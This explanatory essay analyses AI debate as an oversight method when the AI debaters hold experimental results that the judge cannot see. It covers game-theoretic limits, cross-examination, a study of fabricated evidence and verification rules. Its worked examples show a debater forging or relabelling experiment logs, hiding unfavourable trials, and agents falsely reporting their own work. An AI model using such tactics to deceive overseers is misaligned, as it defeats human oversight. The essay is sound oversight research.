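# AI debate when the debaters hold experimental results the judge cannot see

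## Debating over experiments the judge has not seen

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems that know or understand more than the people training them.

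Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their outputs, and a rater's understanding of the subject limits how accurate those ratings can be. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on scientific experiments, where someone who does not understand the science cannot tell whether a revision made the report better or worse. The problem is harder when the debaters ran the experiments and the judge has not seen the results, because even a judge who understands the science perfectly must rely on the debaters' account of what happened.

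### How a debate runs

In the game Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Only the winner gets the reward, so each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

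In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical treatment of the same game, the first debater's expected payoff is the probability *p* that the judge accepts its case, and the second debater's is 1 − *p*. The truth can affect these payoffs only through the judge's verdict.

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one instead, which lets them measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Assigning sides also guarantees that someone argues for the wrong answer, which matters with human debaters because they might otherwise tell the truth out of habit.

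Rounds and scoring vary between experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), both debaters wrote at the same time in each of three rounds, and in one variant the judge could question them after each round. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. Judges gave a probability for each answer after every round, and a debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on its answer. A debater whose answer ended at 80% scored −0.32 and its opponent −2.32. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each further round the judge asked for. Judges therefore did best by reporting their real beliefs and stopping once another round would add little.

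All this takes place during training. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the system can state its answer without a debate.

### Why lying should lose

The scheme rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alaska's advocate objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can think of nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

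Each debater picks the reply that most damages the other's case rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, so a short exchange can stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments. A debater who made a false statement about passports would help the opponent, provided the judge could recognise the opponent's correction as correct.

In self-play, a system debates a copy of itself and training reinforces whatever won. If opponents reliably expose lies, lying wins less often than honesty, so training discourages it. Irving and colleagues hope that this process settles in a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater gains by changing its strategy alone, and that both debaters then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives a conditional version of the argument. If a sound debate protocol exists for a class of questions, the debater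 on the correct side has a strategy that needs only limited computation and has at least a fixed chance of winning against any opponent. This result depends heavily on its condition, because a sound protocol already includes a judging procedure that separates right answers from wrong ones.

The incentive to be honest can fail even with a good judge. The debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues also describe a cycle that could appear in training. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

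*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, raises a more basic doubt about debate. It lists as an open question whether debate's central assumption holds outside domains where people can easily check the facts. When only the debaters have seen an experiment, its results are about as hard for the judge to check as any fact could be.

### Consultancy

To test whether the opposing debater contributes anything, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge questions it. The consultant is assigned its answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge got as much argument per round as in a debate.

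Consultancy was designed as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people score a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what scores well. If the people scoring cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful, which is what a consultant with the wrong answer tries to do.

A judge who believes every consultant will be 50% accurate, because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. To do better, the judge has to catch some of the consultants who are wrong. On stories that the judges could not read, Michael and colleagues measured judge accuracy of 74% with consultancy and 84% with debate, but both debaters had read the story. If one debater knows nothing about the evidence, its objections may be no better than the judge's own, and the debate becomes more like consultancy.

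### Private evidence

Private evidence here means results that one or both debaters hold and the judge has not seen. Irving and colleagues allowed for material too large to show a judge, such as an enormous photograph of the sky, by letting the debaters reveal small pieces of it. They required that the revealed piece not itself be a lie. In their example, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

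AI systems now do enough research for this situation to arise in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that a person gives a broad instruction and oversees the work, while the AI does most of it. Anthropic also counted about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering.

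Anthropic measured both figures itself, and neither is a count of results that no person has inspected. Still, with 30,000 agents running at once, it seems very likely that people read only a small part of what the agents record. The word "leads" may also overstate AI's role. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and mostly use the models as research assistants, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon grow.

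METR's work also includes a case in which humans held evidence their readers could not see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers have the conclusions but only part of the evidence behind them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

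An invented example shows the same problem in a debate. Two AI debaters have tested whether a change in training lowers the rate at which an agent files false reports about its own work. In their log, 30 of the 100 runs without the change ended in a false report, as did 27 of the 100 runs with it. Debater A tells the judge, who has seen none of the runs, that the rate fell from 30% to 10%. Debater B says that it barely moved.

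In the setup described, both debaters hold the same records. B knows the true figure, so B can contradict A on the exact point where A is lying. B's difficulty is getting the judge to believe the correction. In most information-asymmetric debate experiments, where the debaters can read the source material and the judge cannot, both debaters also have the same material. For example, Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues gave both debaters the same story.

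Suppose instead that each debater did its own 200 runs and has never seen the other's log. B then has reason to doubt A's 10%, but cannot say which entry in A's log is wrong, or whether any is. Even if both report honestly, their results could differ. If the true rate with the change were 27%, one batch of 100 runs could easily contain 22 false reports and another 32.

A may also be the only debater that ran an experiment. B can ask how A defined a false report, or argue that training changes of this kind rarely have such large effects, but it has no figure of its own to compare with A's. Even if B argues as well as A, it lacks the facts to refute the lie.

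One refinement that Irving and colleagues suggest is relevant to these last two situations. It would give each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it works. This would make an intentional lie "trivial to discover if not to refute". B might learn from A's activations that A made up the 10%, but the judge would still have only B's word against A's.

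### How an experiment differs from a hidden text

Most of the evidence on debate with hidden material comes from debates about stories. Stories are unusually convenient to hide because they existed before the debate, neither debater wrote them, and software can check quotations against the original word for word. Michael and colleagues point out that if a debate could go on forever, the debaters could reveal the entire story and the judge would know as much as they do.

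An experiment log provides no such end point, because the debater that ran the experiment also chose the tasks, decided what would count as a false report and wrote the log. A judge who reads all 200 entries in the example still has to trust that the debater recorded them faithfully, since checking a quotation against the log shows only that the log contains those words.

Unlike the text of a story, experimental results also vary by chance, so a second set of 200 runs would almost certainly give different totals. In the example, the measured drop is 3 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in such a difference) of about 6.4 points. The log is therefore consistent with no effect or with a true drop of up to about 15 points. It is not consistent with A's claim, because if the true rate with the change were 10%, 100 runs would contain 27 or more false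 reports only about once in a million attempts.

A dishonest debater can exploit noise. Irving and colleagues discuss a debate over a long simulation with a random element in each step. A debater could choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. The opponent could answer with a second plausible run that ends differently, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply just as effectively against a fair sample. Irving and colleagues left open what a good protocol for such cases would be.

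A debater that ran its experiments alone can also leave out the ones that went badly, whereas when both debaters have read the same story, either can quote a passage that the other skipped. Suppose A had repeated the whole comparison several times and reported only the repetition with the largest drop. Each run it showed would be real. The others would be undisclosed trials, meaning experiments that a debater ran but did not report, and B could not point to them without knowing that they took place.

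Repeating the experiment would avoid much of this problem, but it takes far more work than checking a quotation. Each run in the example requires setting an agent a task, waiting for it to finish and comparing its report with what it did. The number of runs the judge needs depends on the claim. By the usual statistical standard (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at a 5% significance threshold), distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 10% takes about 60 runs in each group, while distinguishing 30% from 27% takes about 3,500. A judge limited to a few hundred runs could therefore test A's claim, but could not tell whether the training change has a small effect or none.

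## What a judge can learn when no claim can be checked

In the training example, Debater A claims a large drop in false reports and Debater B denies it. Suppose the judge cannot rerun anything and will never find out whether its verdict was right. If both debaters argue as well as they can and care only about winning, the debate gives the judge no information about which of them is right, whatever method the judge uses to reach a verdict.

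### The limit, step by step

The judge follows a rule that gives, for every possible transcript, the probability of picking answer A. The rule can favour detail, count evasions against a debater, or include follow-up questions. It can depend only on the transcript, because the judge has no other evidence.

Both debaters can send any message, whatever the experiment showed. For example, A can write "10 of 100" when the log contains 27 false reports. The messages are the moves in a game, and the judge's rule sets the payoffs. The game is zero-sum because any increase in one debater's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount. Neither the moves nor the payoffs depend on which answer is true, so the debaters play the same game either way.

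Length limits keep the number of possible transcripts finite, so the debate is a finite zero-sum game and, by the minimax theorem, has a single value *v*. Debater A has a way of arguing that wins with probability at least *v* against any opponent, and Debater B has a way of arguing that holds A to at most *v*. If both argue this way, A wins with probability *v* whether its answer is true or false.

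Let *p* be the probability, before the debate, that answer A is true. The judge is right with probability *v* when A is true and 1 − *v* when A is false, so

judge accuracy = *pv* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*).

The judge's accuracy is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, with weights *v* and 1 − *v*, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The judge could reach that maximum by ignoring the debate and always picking the answer that looked more likely beforehand. If each answer is right half the time, as in most debate experiments, accuracy is 50% whatever rule the judge uses.

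In the training example, suppose 30% of changes like this one produce a large drop in false reports, so *p* = 0.3. A judge that always picks B is right 70% of the time. Now suppose the judge instead believes whichever debater describes the runs more fully, and tosses a coin if the accounts are equally full. Whichever log is real, A can describe 100 runs with 10 false reports and B can describe 100 runs with 27. The accounts are equally full, so the judge tosses a coin and its accuracy drops to 50%. If A's story is a little more appealing and wins 60% of the time, accuracy is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 46%.

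Even the 70% is less useful than it looks. The judge that always picks B is right only when the change did little, so it never learns of the surprising results, where the change worked.

If a single speaker always wants the listener to take the same action, and sending a message does not itself change anyone's payoff, the speaker's messages carry no information in any equilibrium. This is a standard result in economics (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). It applies to a consultant whose evidence nobody can check, and adding a second debater with the opposite aim does not help.

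### What the proof assumes

The argument needs six assumptions:

- Either debater can send any message, true or false, equally cheaply and convincingly.
- The judge knows nothing about this particular experiment except what the debaters tell it.
- Rewards depend only on the verdict, and nobody penalises a winner whose answer later turns out to be false.
- One debater's gain is always the other's loss.
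- Both debaters argue as well as the rules allow.
- At least one debater knows which answer is right.

Judges in some experiments have beaten chance with nothing to check, so at least one assumption must have failed there.

The last assumption matters when each debater has run its own experiment. Suppose each debater privately tosses a coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Debater A argues that they do. The judge asks both for their results and rules for A if the reports match. If both report honestly, the judge is always right. Neither debater knows anything about the other's coin, so each expects to win half the time whatever it reports. Lying neither helps nor hurts a debater's chances, so training would not push it towards honesty. The judge can also learn less this way as either debater's own evidence comes closer to settling the question, which 200 runs often would.

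**Lying may be difficult or carry a penalty.** Economists usually study cases where speakers can either lie freely or withhold information but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these cases as the ends of a continuum, with lies that carry a penalty in between.

Suppose the judge believes whichever debater produces a complete log, and tosses a coin if both do. A debater on the wrong side always loses without a log but wins half the time with a forged one, so it will forge a log whenever the effort is worth less to it than half a win. The judge then does no better than chance. If forging takes more effort than that, only the honest debater produces a log, and the judge is always right. A language model can write a hundred plausible log entries with very little effort.

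Forgery might also fail. If 20% of forged logs contain a flaw that the judge can see, the judge's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. A model with honesty training might lie badly or refuse to lie, which would also raise accuracy. But if lying still wins some debates, training the model to win would probably weaken this reluctance.

**The judge may have a signal of its own.** Suppose the two answers are equally likely, and a colleague who is right 70% of the time tells the judge what the experiment found. The judge can be right 70% of the time by following the colleague. If there are only two possible logs, no debate can raise this figure, because each debater can argue exactly as it would if its own answer were true. The transcripts then look the same in both cases, and only the colleague's report differs. A debater on the wrong side might find an even better strategy, but it never has to do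 worse than it would with this one.

A signal is more useful if it concerns details the debaters cannot predict. For example, if the judge has seen a few of the runs and the debaters do not know which ones, a log they invent may contradict what the judge saw.

**A later experiment may reveal the truth.** Suppose somebody repeats the experiment properly after 5% of debates, and a debater found to have won with a false answer loses *L* times the value of a win. A dishonest win is worth 1 − 0.05*L* on average, so a debater that knows it is wrong does better to concede once *L* exceeds 20. The judge would then be right even in the 95% of debates where nobody repeats the experiment. This requires that debaters can concede or choose their own answers, and that the penalty is part of the system's training. The penalty would also fall on debaters whose honest results were misleading by chance, which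 could make them reluctant to report anything uncertain.

### Debaters whose interests partly align

Economists call messages cheap talk when a sender can send them without penalty, whatever the truth is. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender reveals only a range containing the number.

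Wolitzky works through a case where the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the number, while the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed bias *b*. If *b* is 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has just two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", to which the receiver responds with 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to misreport. In general the dividing point is 1/2 − 2*b*, which reaches zero when *b* is 0.25. At that bias or above, the sender conveys nothing. The interests of a debater that only wants to win are even further from the judge's, since it wants to move the judge as far as possible towards its own answer whatever the number is.

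*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert, who speaks after hearing the first. Both know the truth perfectly, yet no equilibrium reveals it in full. In the 1999 version of the paper, the decision maker gains nothing by adding the more biased expert if both are biased in the same direction, but benefits from consulting both if they are biased in opposite directions. Two experts who would each reveal nothing alone can together reveal the truth exactly over part of its range.

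This result requires at least one expert with a moderate bias, so it is less encouraging for debate than it looks. Krishna and Morgan conclude that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value", and debaters that care only about winning are extremists in this sense.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) gives a more hopeful result. If the decision has more than one dimension, two experts can generally reveal everything, however strongly their interests conflict with the decision maker's. The working version (Battaglini, 1999) illustrates this with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmentalists presented evidence about health, the car industry presented evidence about jobs, and the House learned a good deal from both.

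In Battaglini's equilibrium, the decision maker asks each of two experts only about the direction in which that expert has no stake. Each expert is indifferent about what to report, so it is willing to tell the truth, and the two reports together identify the state. This requires the experts' biases to lie along different lines. In an ordinary debate they lie along the same line, because one debater wants answer A and the other wants the opposite answer. Reporting more measurements from the experiment does not change this, because the reward still depends on a single verdict.

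A designer could give the debaters different stakes. For example, one debater's reward could depend on the verdict about false reports, and the other's on a separate verdict about whether the training change slows the agent down. The judge would ask each debater about the other's subject. But indifference is a weak basis for honesty, as in the coin example, and a slight interest in the other verdict could lead a debater to lie. Wolitzky also describes a later result by Ambrus and Takahashi. For some bounded sets of possible states, full revelation fails if the experts have even a small chance of observing the wrong state. Error rates and running times are bounded, and measurements of them are often wrong.

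The judge could also threaten both debaters with a bad outcome if their reports disagree. This can support honest reporting in theory, but Battaglini shows that such equilibria can fail when the experts make small errors. Two honest debaters that ran separate experiments would often report different totals by chance, and the judge would punish both.

A scoring rule can accidentally give the debaters a shared interest. Under the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used, the debaters' scores add up to −2.64 if the judge's final judgement is 80% to 20%, and to −2 if it is 50% to 50%. The game is therefore not quite zero-sum, and the proof does not strictly apply. But the debaters' shared interest is in leaving the judge undecided, which seems unlikely to help the judge.

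More rounds of talk can also help when interests partly align. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information. When the debaters are fully opposed, extra rounds can change *v*, but *v* is still the same whether A's answer is true or false.

### What cross-examination adds

A questioner who cannot verify a story can still check whether it is consistent. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes a debate rule based on this idea. The researchers ran debates between people on tricky physics questions and found that dishonest debaters escaped refutation by changing what their earlier statements meant. They therefore let a debater question copies of its opponent, taken from the moment when the opponent made the statement.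 The copies cannot communicate with each other, and the questioner can quote their answers to the judge.

A dishonest debater must then either settle every detail of its argument in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed argument to attack, or improvise and risk having its copies contradict each other. Barnes and colleagues report that the rule seemed to help in practice.

Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. It extends the questions debate can settle from those in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to those in NEXP, whose answers may have proofs far too long for the judge to read. Every supposed proof of a false mathematical claim contains an error somewhere. Copies of a debater defending such a claim must either agree on a proof that contains the error, which the opponent can point to, or disagree about what the proof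 is.

A false claim about an experiment need not contain any such error. In the training example, A can take the genuine log and relabel 17 of the 27 false reports as accurate. The altered log has 10 false reports in 100 runs, the totals add up, and every task and timestamp is real. If A prepares this log before making its opening statement, all of its copies will give the same answers about it. B knows which 17 entries are wrong, but the judge has only B's word for it. Many coherent logs are possible, and the judge cannot tell from their coherence which one describes what happened.

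The proof of the basic limit also covers cross-examining a copy, because the copy's answers are more messages that A can send whether or not they are true. Cross-examination makes lies harder to construct, so it catches debaters that improvise or cannot keep a large set of made-up results consistent. A capable AI system with time to prepare should have little trouble keeping 100 made-up entries consistent.

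Barnes and colleagues excluded questions that rest on observation alone. They dropped one about how slinkies behave because, although videos settled the answer, nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. They did not expect debate to work when a debater can offer only empirical evidence and no explanation of why the result holds.

### Plausibility and fabricated evidence

Some questions seem to need evidence that a debate cannot produce. For example, it might take studies spanning several generations to settle how far a trait depends on nature or nurture. A debater cannot run such a study during the debate, and a judge cannot check one. One reply is that the judge only needs to find one debater's claim more plausible than the other's, without verifying every step. A debater can make a false claim less plausible by exposing its weak points, even without proving an alternative.

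This reply works when the judge can assess the weak points itself. If A's reasoning contains a statistical mistake, B can explain it and the judge can follow the explanation. A figure like "10 of 100" has no weak point that the judge can assess, so the judge is left with *p*, its sense before the debate of how often such changes work.

A dishonest debater can also make a false claim plausible. In *The Facade of Truth* (January 2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues tested how far invented evidence shifts language models' beliefs. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, covering eight subjects and three levels of difficulty. The easiest claims contradicted known facts outright, and the hardest stayed close to the article but changed its meaning.

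GPT-4.1 then invented supporting evidence for each claim, working in three roles. As planner it drafted the evidence, as reviewer it looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and as refiner it rewrote the evidence to remove those conflicts. Seven models (counting one model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately) rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, with and without the evidence.

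Belief scores for the false claims rose by an average of 93.0% in relative terms, which does not mean that the models came to accept 93% of the claims. For GPT-5, average belief in the hardest claims went from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 after three rounds of refinement, or from fairly clear disbelief to fairly clear belief. The planner's first drafts lowered the score to 1.72, but one round of refinement raised it to 3.57. Crude fabrication can therefore reduce belief, but making it convincing took only a few more calls to a model weaker than GPT-5.

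Qwen-turbo was easier to convince with its reasoning mode on, with belief scores 23.1% higher than when it was off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they are given and prioritise a coherent story over prior knowledge. A single piece of refined evidence raised GPT-5's scores by 85.4%. Human experts rated 89.5% of the evidence credible, so they were not obviously harder to convince.

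The models saw evidence from only one side, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. An opponent might have supplied counter-evidence or reminded the model to be suspicious. The evidence also imitated journalism, with expert statements and leaked reports, so the results might differ for experiment logs. Even so, the study suggests that model judges may fall short of the limit derived above. A judge can reach that limit only by ignoring evidence that either side could have invented, and these models gave such evidence a great deal of weight.

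Wan and colleagues also tried a defence in which another model describes the intent behind the evidence before the judge reads it. These warnings lowered belief in the false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%. However, a judge that had simply become more suspicious of all evidence would show the same drop, and in a debate it would also be more suspicious of a debater that reported its results truthfully.

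## How a few checkable facts discipline a debate

In the training example, Debater A could relabel 17 of the 27 false reports in its log, and the judge had only Debater B's word that the labels were wrong. Now suppose a third party kept the original recordings of the runs, and the judge has time to open one. B holds the same records as A, so it can name one of the 17 altered entries. The judge opens that recording, finds a false report that A's log labels accurate, and rules for B.

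One check is enough because B knows which recording the judge should open. A judge who opened one at random would find an altered entry only 17% of the time, and one who opened five would find none 39% of the time. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies this problem without an opponent, where a single speaker knows two facts and the listener can check at most one. If both facts have to be true and the listener picks one at random, a speaker with one false claim goes undetected half the time.

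### When a lie stops paying

Let *G* be the rise in a debater's chance of winning if it lies and nobody tests the lie. Let *D* be the fall in its chance of winning if the judge does test it. Both are relative to telling the truth. Let *c* be the chance that the opponent points out the lie and the judge's test exposes it. On average, lying changes the debater's chance of winning by (1 − *c*)*G* − *cD*, so it does not pay when

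*c* > *G* / (*G* + *D*).

Suppose the debaters choose their own answers, and each wins half the time if both are honest. An undetected lie would raise a debater's chance of winning to 80%, and a debater caught lying always loses. Then *G* is 0.3 and *D* is 0.5, so lying reduces a debater's chance of winning once *c* exceeds 37.5%.

The threshold is much higher for a debater that has to defend a wrong answer. If it would win only 10% of the time without lying, *G* is 0.7 and *D* is 0.1, so *c* has to exceed 87.5%. If it has no chance without lying, *D* is zero, and it loses nothing by trying any lie that might go uncaught. Experiments that assign sides can therefore show how often judges catch lies, but they give the debater on the wrong side little reason to be honest. Letting debaters choose their answers would raise *D*, and so would adding a penalty for caught lies beyond losing the debate.

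*c* also depends on what the opponent knows. If only A ran the experiment, B cannot tell which entries A altered, so B's choice of which entry to challenge is no better than a random pick by the judge.

False challenges need a penalty too. If B could challenge an accurate entry without penalty, it could use up the judge's only check and leave A's real evidence in doubt. Under one simple rule, the first challenge ends the debate, and the debater whose claim the recording contradicts loses.

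With such a rule, the judge may rarely need to carry out a check. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it is not, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he in effect admits that she told the truth. Alice can establish many facts about the picture this way without revealing a pixel herself.

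In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob replies that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob's story has to fit all the surrounding pixels, and Alice can reveal the one that fits it worst. They played the game informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie", but left formal experiments for later.

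### What silence tells the judge

A debater that cannot forge a result might still hide it. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument that year.

Suppose A has measured how far the training change cut false reports. The drop is 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 percentage points, each equally likely. A can show the genuine record or say nothing, and it wants the judge to believe the drop was large. If A never showed anything, the judge would expect the average, 10 points, so A would do better to show a drop of 15 or 20. Silence would then mean 0, 5 or 10, which average 5, so A would also show a 10. That leaves 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so A would show a 5 as well. A gains nothing by showing the record only when the drop is 0, so the judge can take silence to mean 0.

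The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If A truthfully says the drop was "at least 5 points", the judge should assume it was exactly 5, because a debater with a drop of 10 would have said "at least 10".

The judge has to know that A has a result, that A could easily show it, and which way A wants to push the verdict. If A might never have run the experiment, it may be silent because it has no result to show. The judge also has to consider why A is silent. A judge who takes evidence at face value would learn nothing from the silence and would still expect a 10-point drop.

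Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when competition between informed parties can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication or knowledge. They find that a sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition at all. For other judges, competition is generally not enough, but it can reduce or even eliminate the need for sophistication or knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

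Opposed interests help when the debaters hold evidence that neither can forge, though they were a handicap when nobody could check anything. Suppose the recorded drop is 3 points and a credulous judge believes it was 10. B wants the judge to believe the drop was smaller, so B shows the record. If the judge believed the drop was zero, A would show it. Whenever the judge is wrong, one debater gains by correcting the mistake, so the judge doesn't need to infer anything from a debater's silence.

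This works only if both debaters hold the record. If A alone ran the experiment, B has no results to show, and the judge must again interpret A's silence. The debaters also need enough room to show everything that matters, which may not be possible with a large experiment.

### The pixel game

Irving and colleagues tested debates in which the debaters could reveal very little evidence, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole digit, and one had to lie about which digit it was. They took turns revealing one pixel from the pen strokes, up to a total of 4 or 6. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that helped their case.

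The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from 4 or 6 random pixels. In the main version, each debater named its digit before revealing any pixels, and the judge ruled for whichever of the two digits looked more likely. In a second version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy with 4 pixels | Accuracy with 6 pixels |
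|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar not committed to a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed to a digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded, so the improvement is not explained by the judge having only two digits to choose between.

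With 4 pixels, most of the gain came from making the liar commit to a digit in advance. A liar that has named a 7 must find pixels that make this image look like a 7, while the honest debater looks for the pixels that fit a 7 worst. Without the commitment, the liar can wait to see which pixels are revealed and steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit fits them.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only pen strokes. An honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Debaters who can quote what a log contains, but cannot show what is missing from it, would have the same difficulty.

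Irving and colleagues used a search program instead of trained debaters. For each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge network to predict how each would end. The results therefore indicate how debates turn out with this judge when both sides play well, but they do not show whether training would produce debaters that play this way.

### How many facts the judge has to see

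Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned the pixel game into a general model called feature debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* The world is an endless list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the correct answer to the question is the value of some function *f* of those features, also from 0 to 1. Both debaters know every feature. Each names an answer, and then they take turns revealing features, one each per round for *N* rounds, so the judge sees 2*N* features.

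The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on each feature, but ignores the fact that the debaters selected them. If the judge ends with the estimate *e*, Debater 1 scores

|*e* − *a*₂| − |*e* − *a*₁|,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two answers, and Debater 2 scores the negative of this. With answers of 0.8 and 0.2 and a final estimate of 0.7, Debater 1 scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

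Kovařík and Carey leave lies about features out of their model because the judge can verify any one feature per debate. Lying about a feature is a poor strategy if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and penalise it, so the option of a single check deters lies in all 2*N* statements.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, *N* rounds are enough for either debater to reveal all of them in its own turns, and the judge's estimate then equals the truth. Since neither debater can stop the other from doing this, the best answer is the true one. An honest debater may need all *N* of its own turns, because the opponent can use its turns to reveal irrelevant features.

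With *N* + 1 relevant features the guarantee disappears, and the error can be 1, the largest possible.

Suppose the question is a conjunction, such as whether all *K* features equal 1 or, more concretely, whether all 10 runs ended without a false report. They all did, but beforehand each run had a 50% chance of containing one. In a three-round debate, the honest debater can show three clean runs, and the dishonest debater shows nothing relevant. The judge then puts the chance that the other seven are clean at 1 in 128.

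Kovařík and Carey get the maximum error with only *N* + 1 features by letting each feature take any value from 0 to 1 and asking whether all of them are exactly 1. The judge assigns zero probability to a feature being exactly 1, so its estimate stays at 0 until it has seen the last feature, which the honest debater never has time to show.

A single false report would have been enough to prove the opposite answer. If the dishonest debater didn't produce one, a judge could infer that none existed, as in Milgrom's argument, but the judge in feature debate doesn't make this inference.

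In the **exclusive-or** case, the answer is 1 if an odd number of the *K* features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is like a coin toss, a single hidden feature leaves the judge at 50%, because it is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged. When *K* is *N* + 1, either debater can keep at least one feature hidden. Both debaters do best by answering 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. Interpreting silence does not help, because no single feature favours either side.

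If features rarely equal 1, the judge also becomes overconfident. It assumes no more 1s will appear, so each new one moves it from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the opposite answer. Sign errors in a data analysis can have the same effect. For example, B shows that A's code reversed a sign, which overturns the conclusion, then A finds a second reversal that restores it, and the judge sides with whoever spoke last.

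A dishonest debater can also stall by bringing up an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. For example, it might truthfully reveal that the clock on the test machine was wrong for half the runs, but not that somebody later corrected the timestamps. The judge's estimate drops to 0 and stays there until the honest debater spends a turn on the correction. Kovařík and Carey also describe problems that take several turns to explain away. In a 10-round debate about a question that depends on 8 features, the honest debater has two turns to spare, so an objection that takes three turns to answer stops it from covering all 8.

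These are worst cases, and Kovařík and Carey also find more favourable ones. If each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, and the debaters reveal one binary digit of a feature at a time, the possible error shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of rounds. This happens well before the judge knows every feature. Debates over independent pieces of evidence, whose effects add up, also tend to do better.

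A result that changes when the debaters swap places is a warning sign. In feature debate, a large advantage for the last speaker implies a large possible error. The pixel game fits this pattern. When the liar had committed to a digit, the honest debater won about 3 percentage points more often by going second. Without the commitment, the difference was 14 to 17 points, and accuracy was lower. However, a debate can fail badly even when the order makes no difference, as in the conjunction with the maximum error.

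### Claiming more than the judge can see

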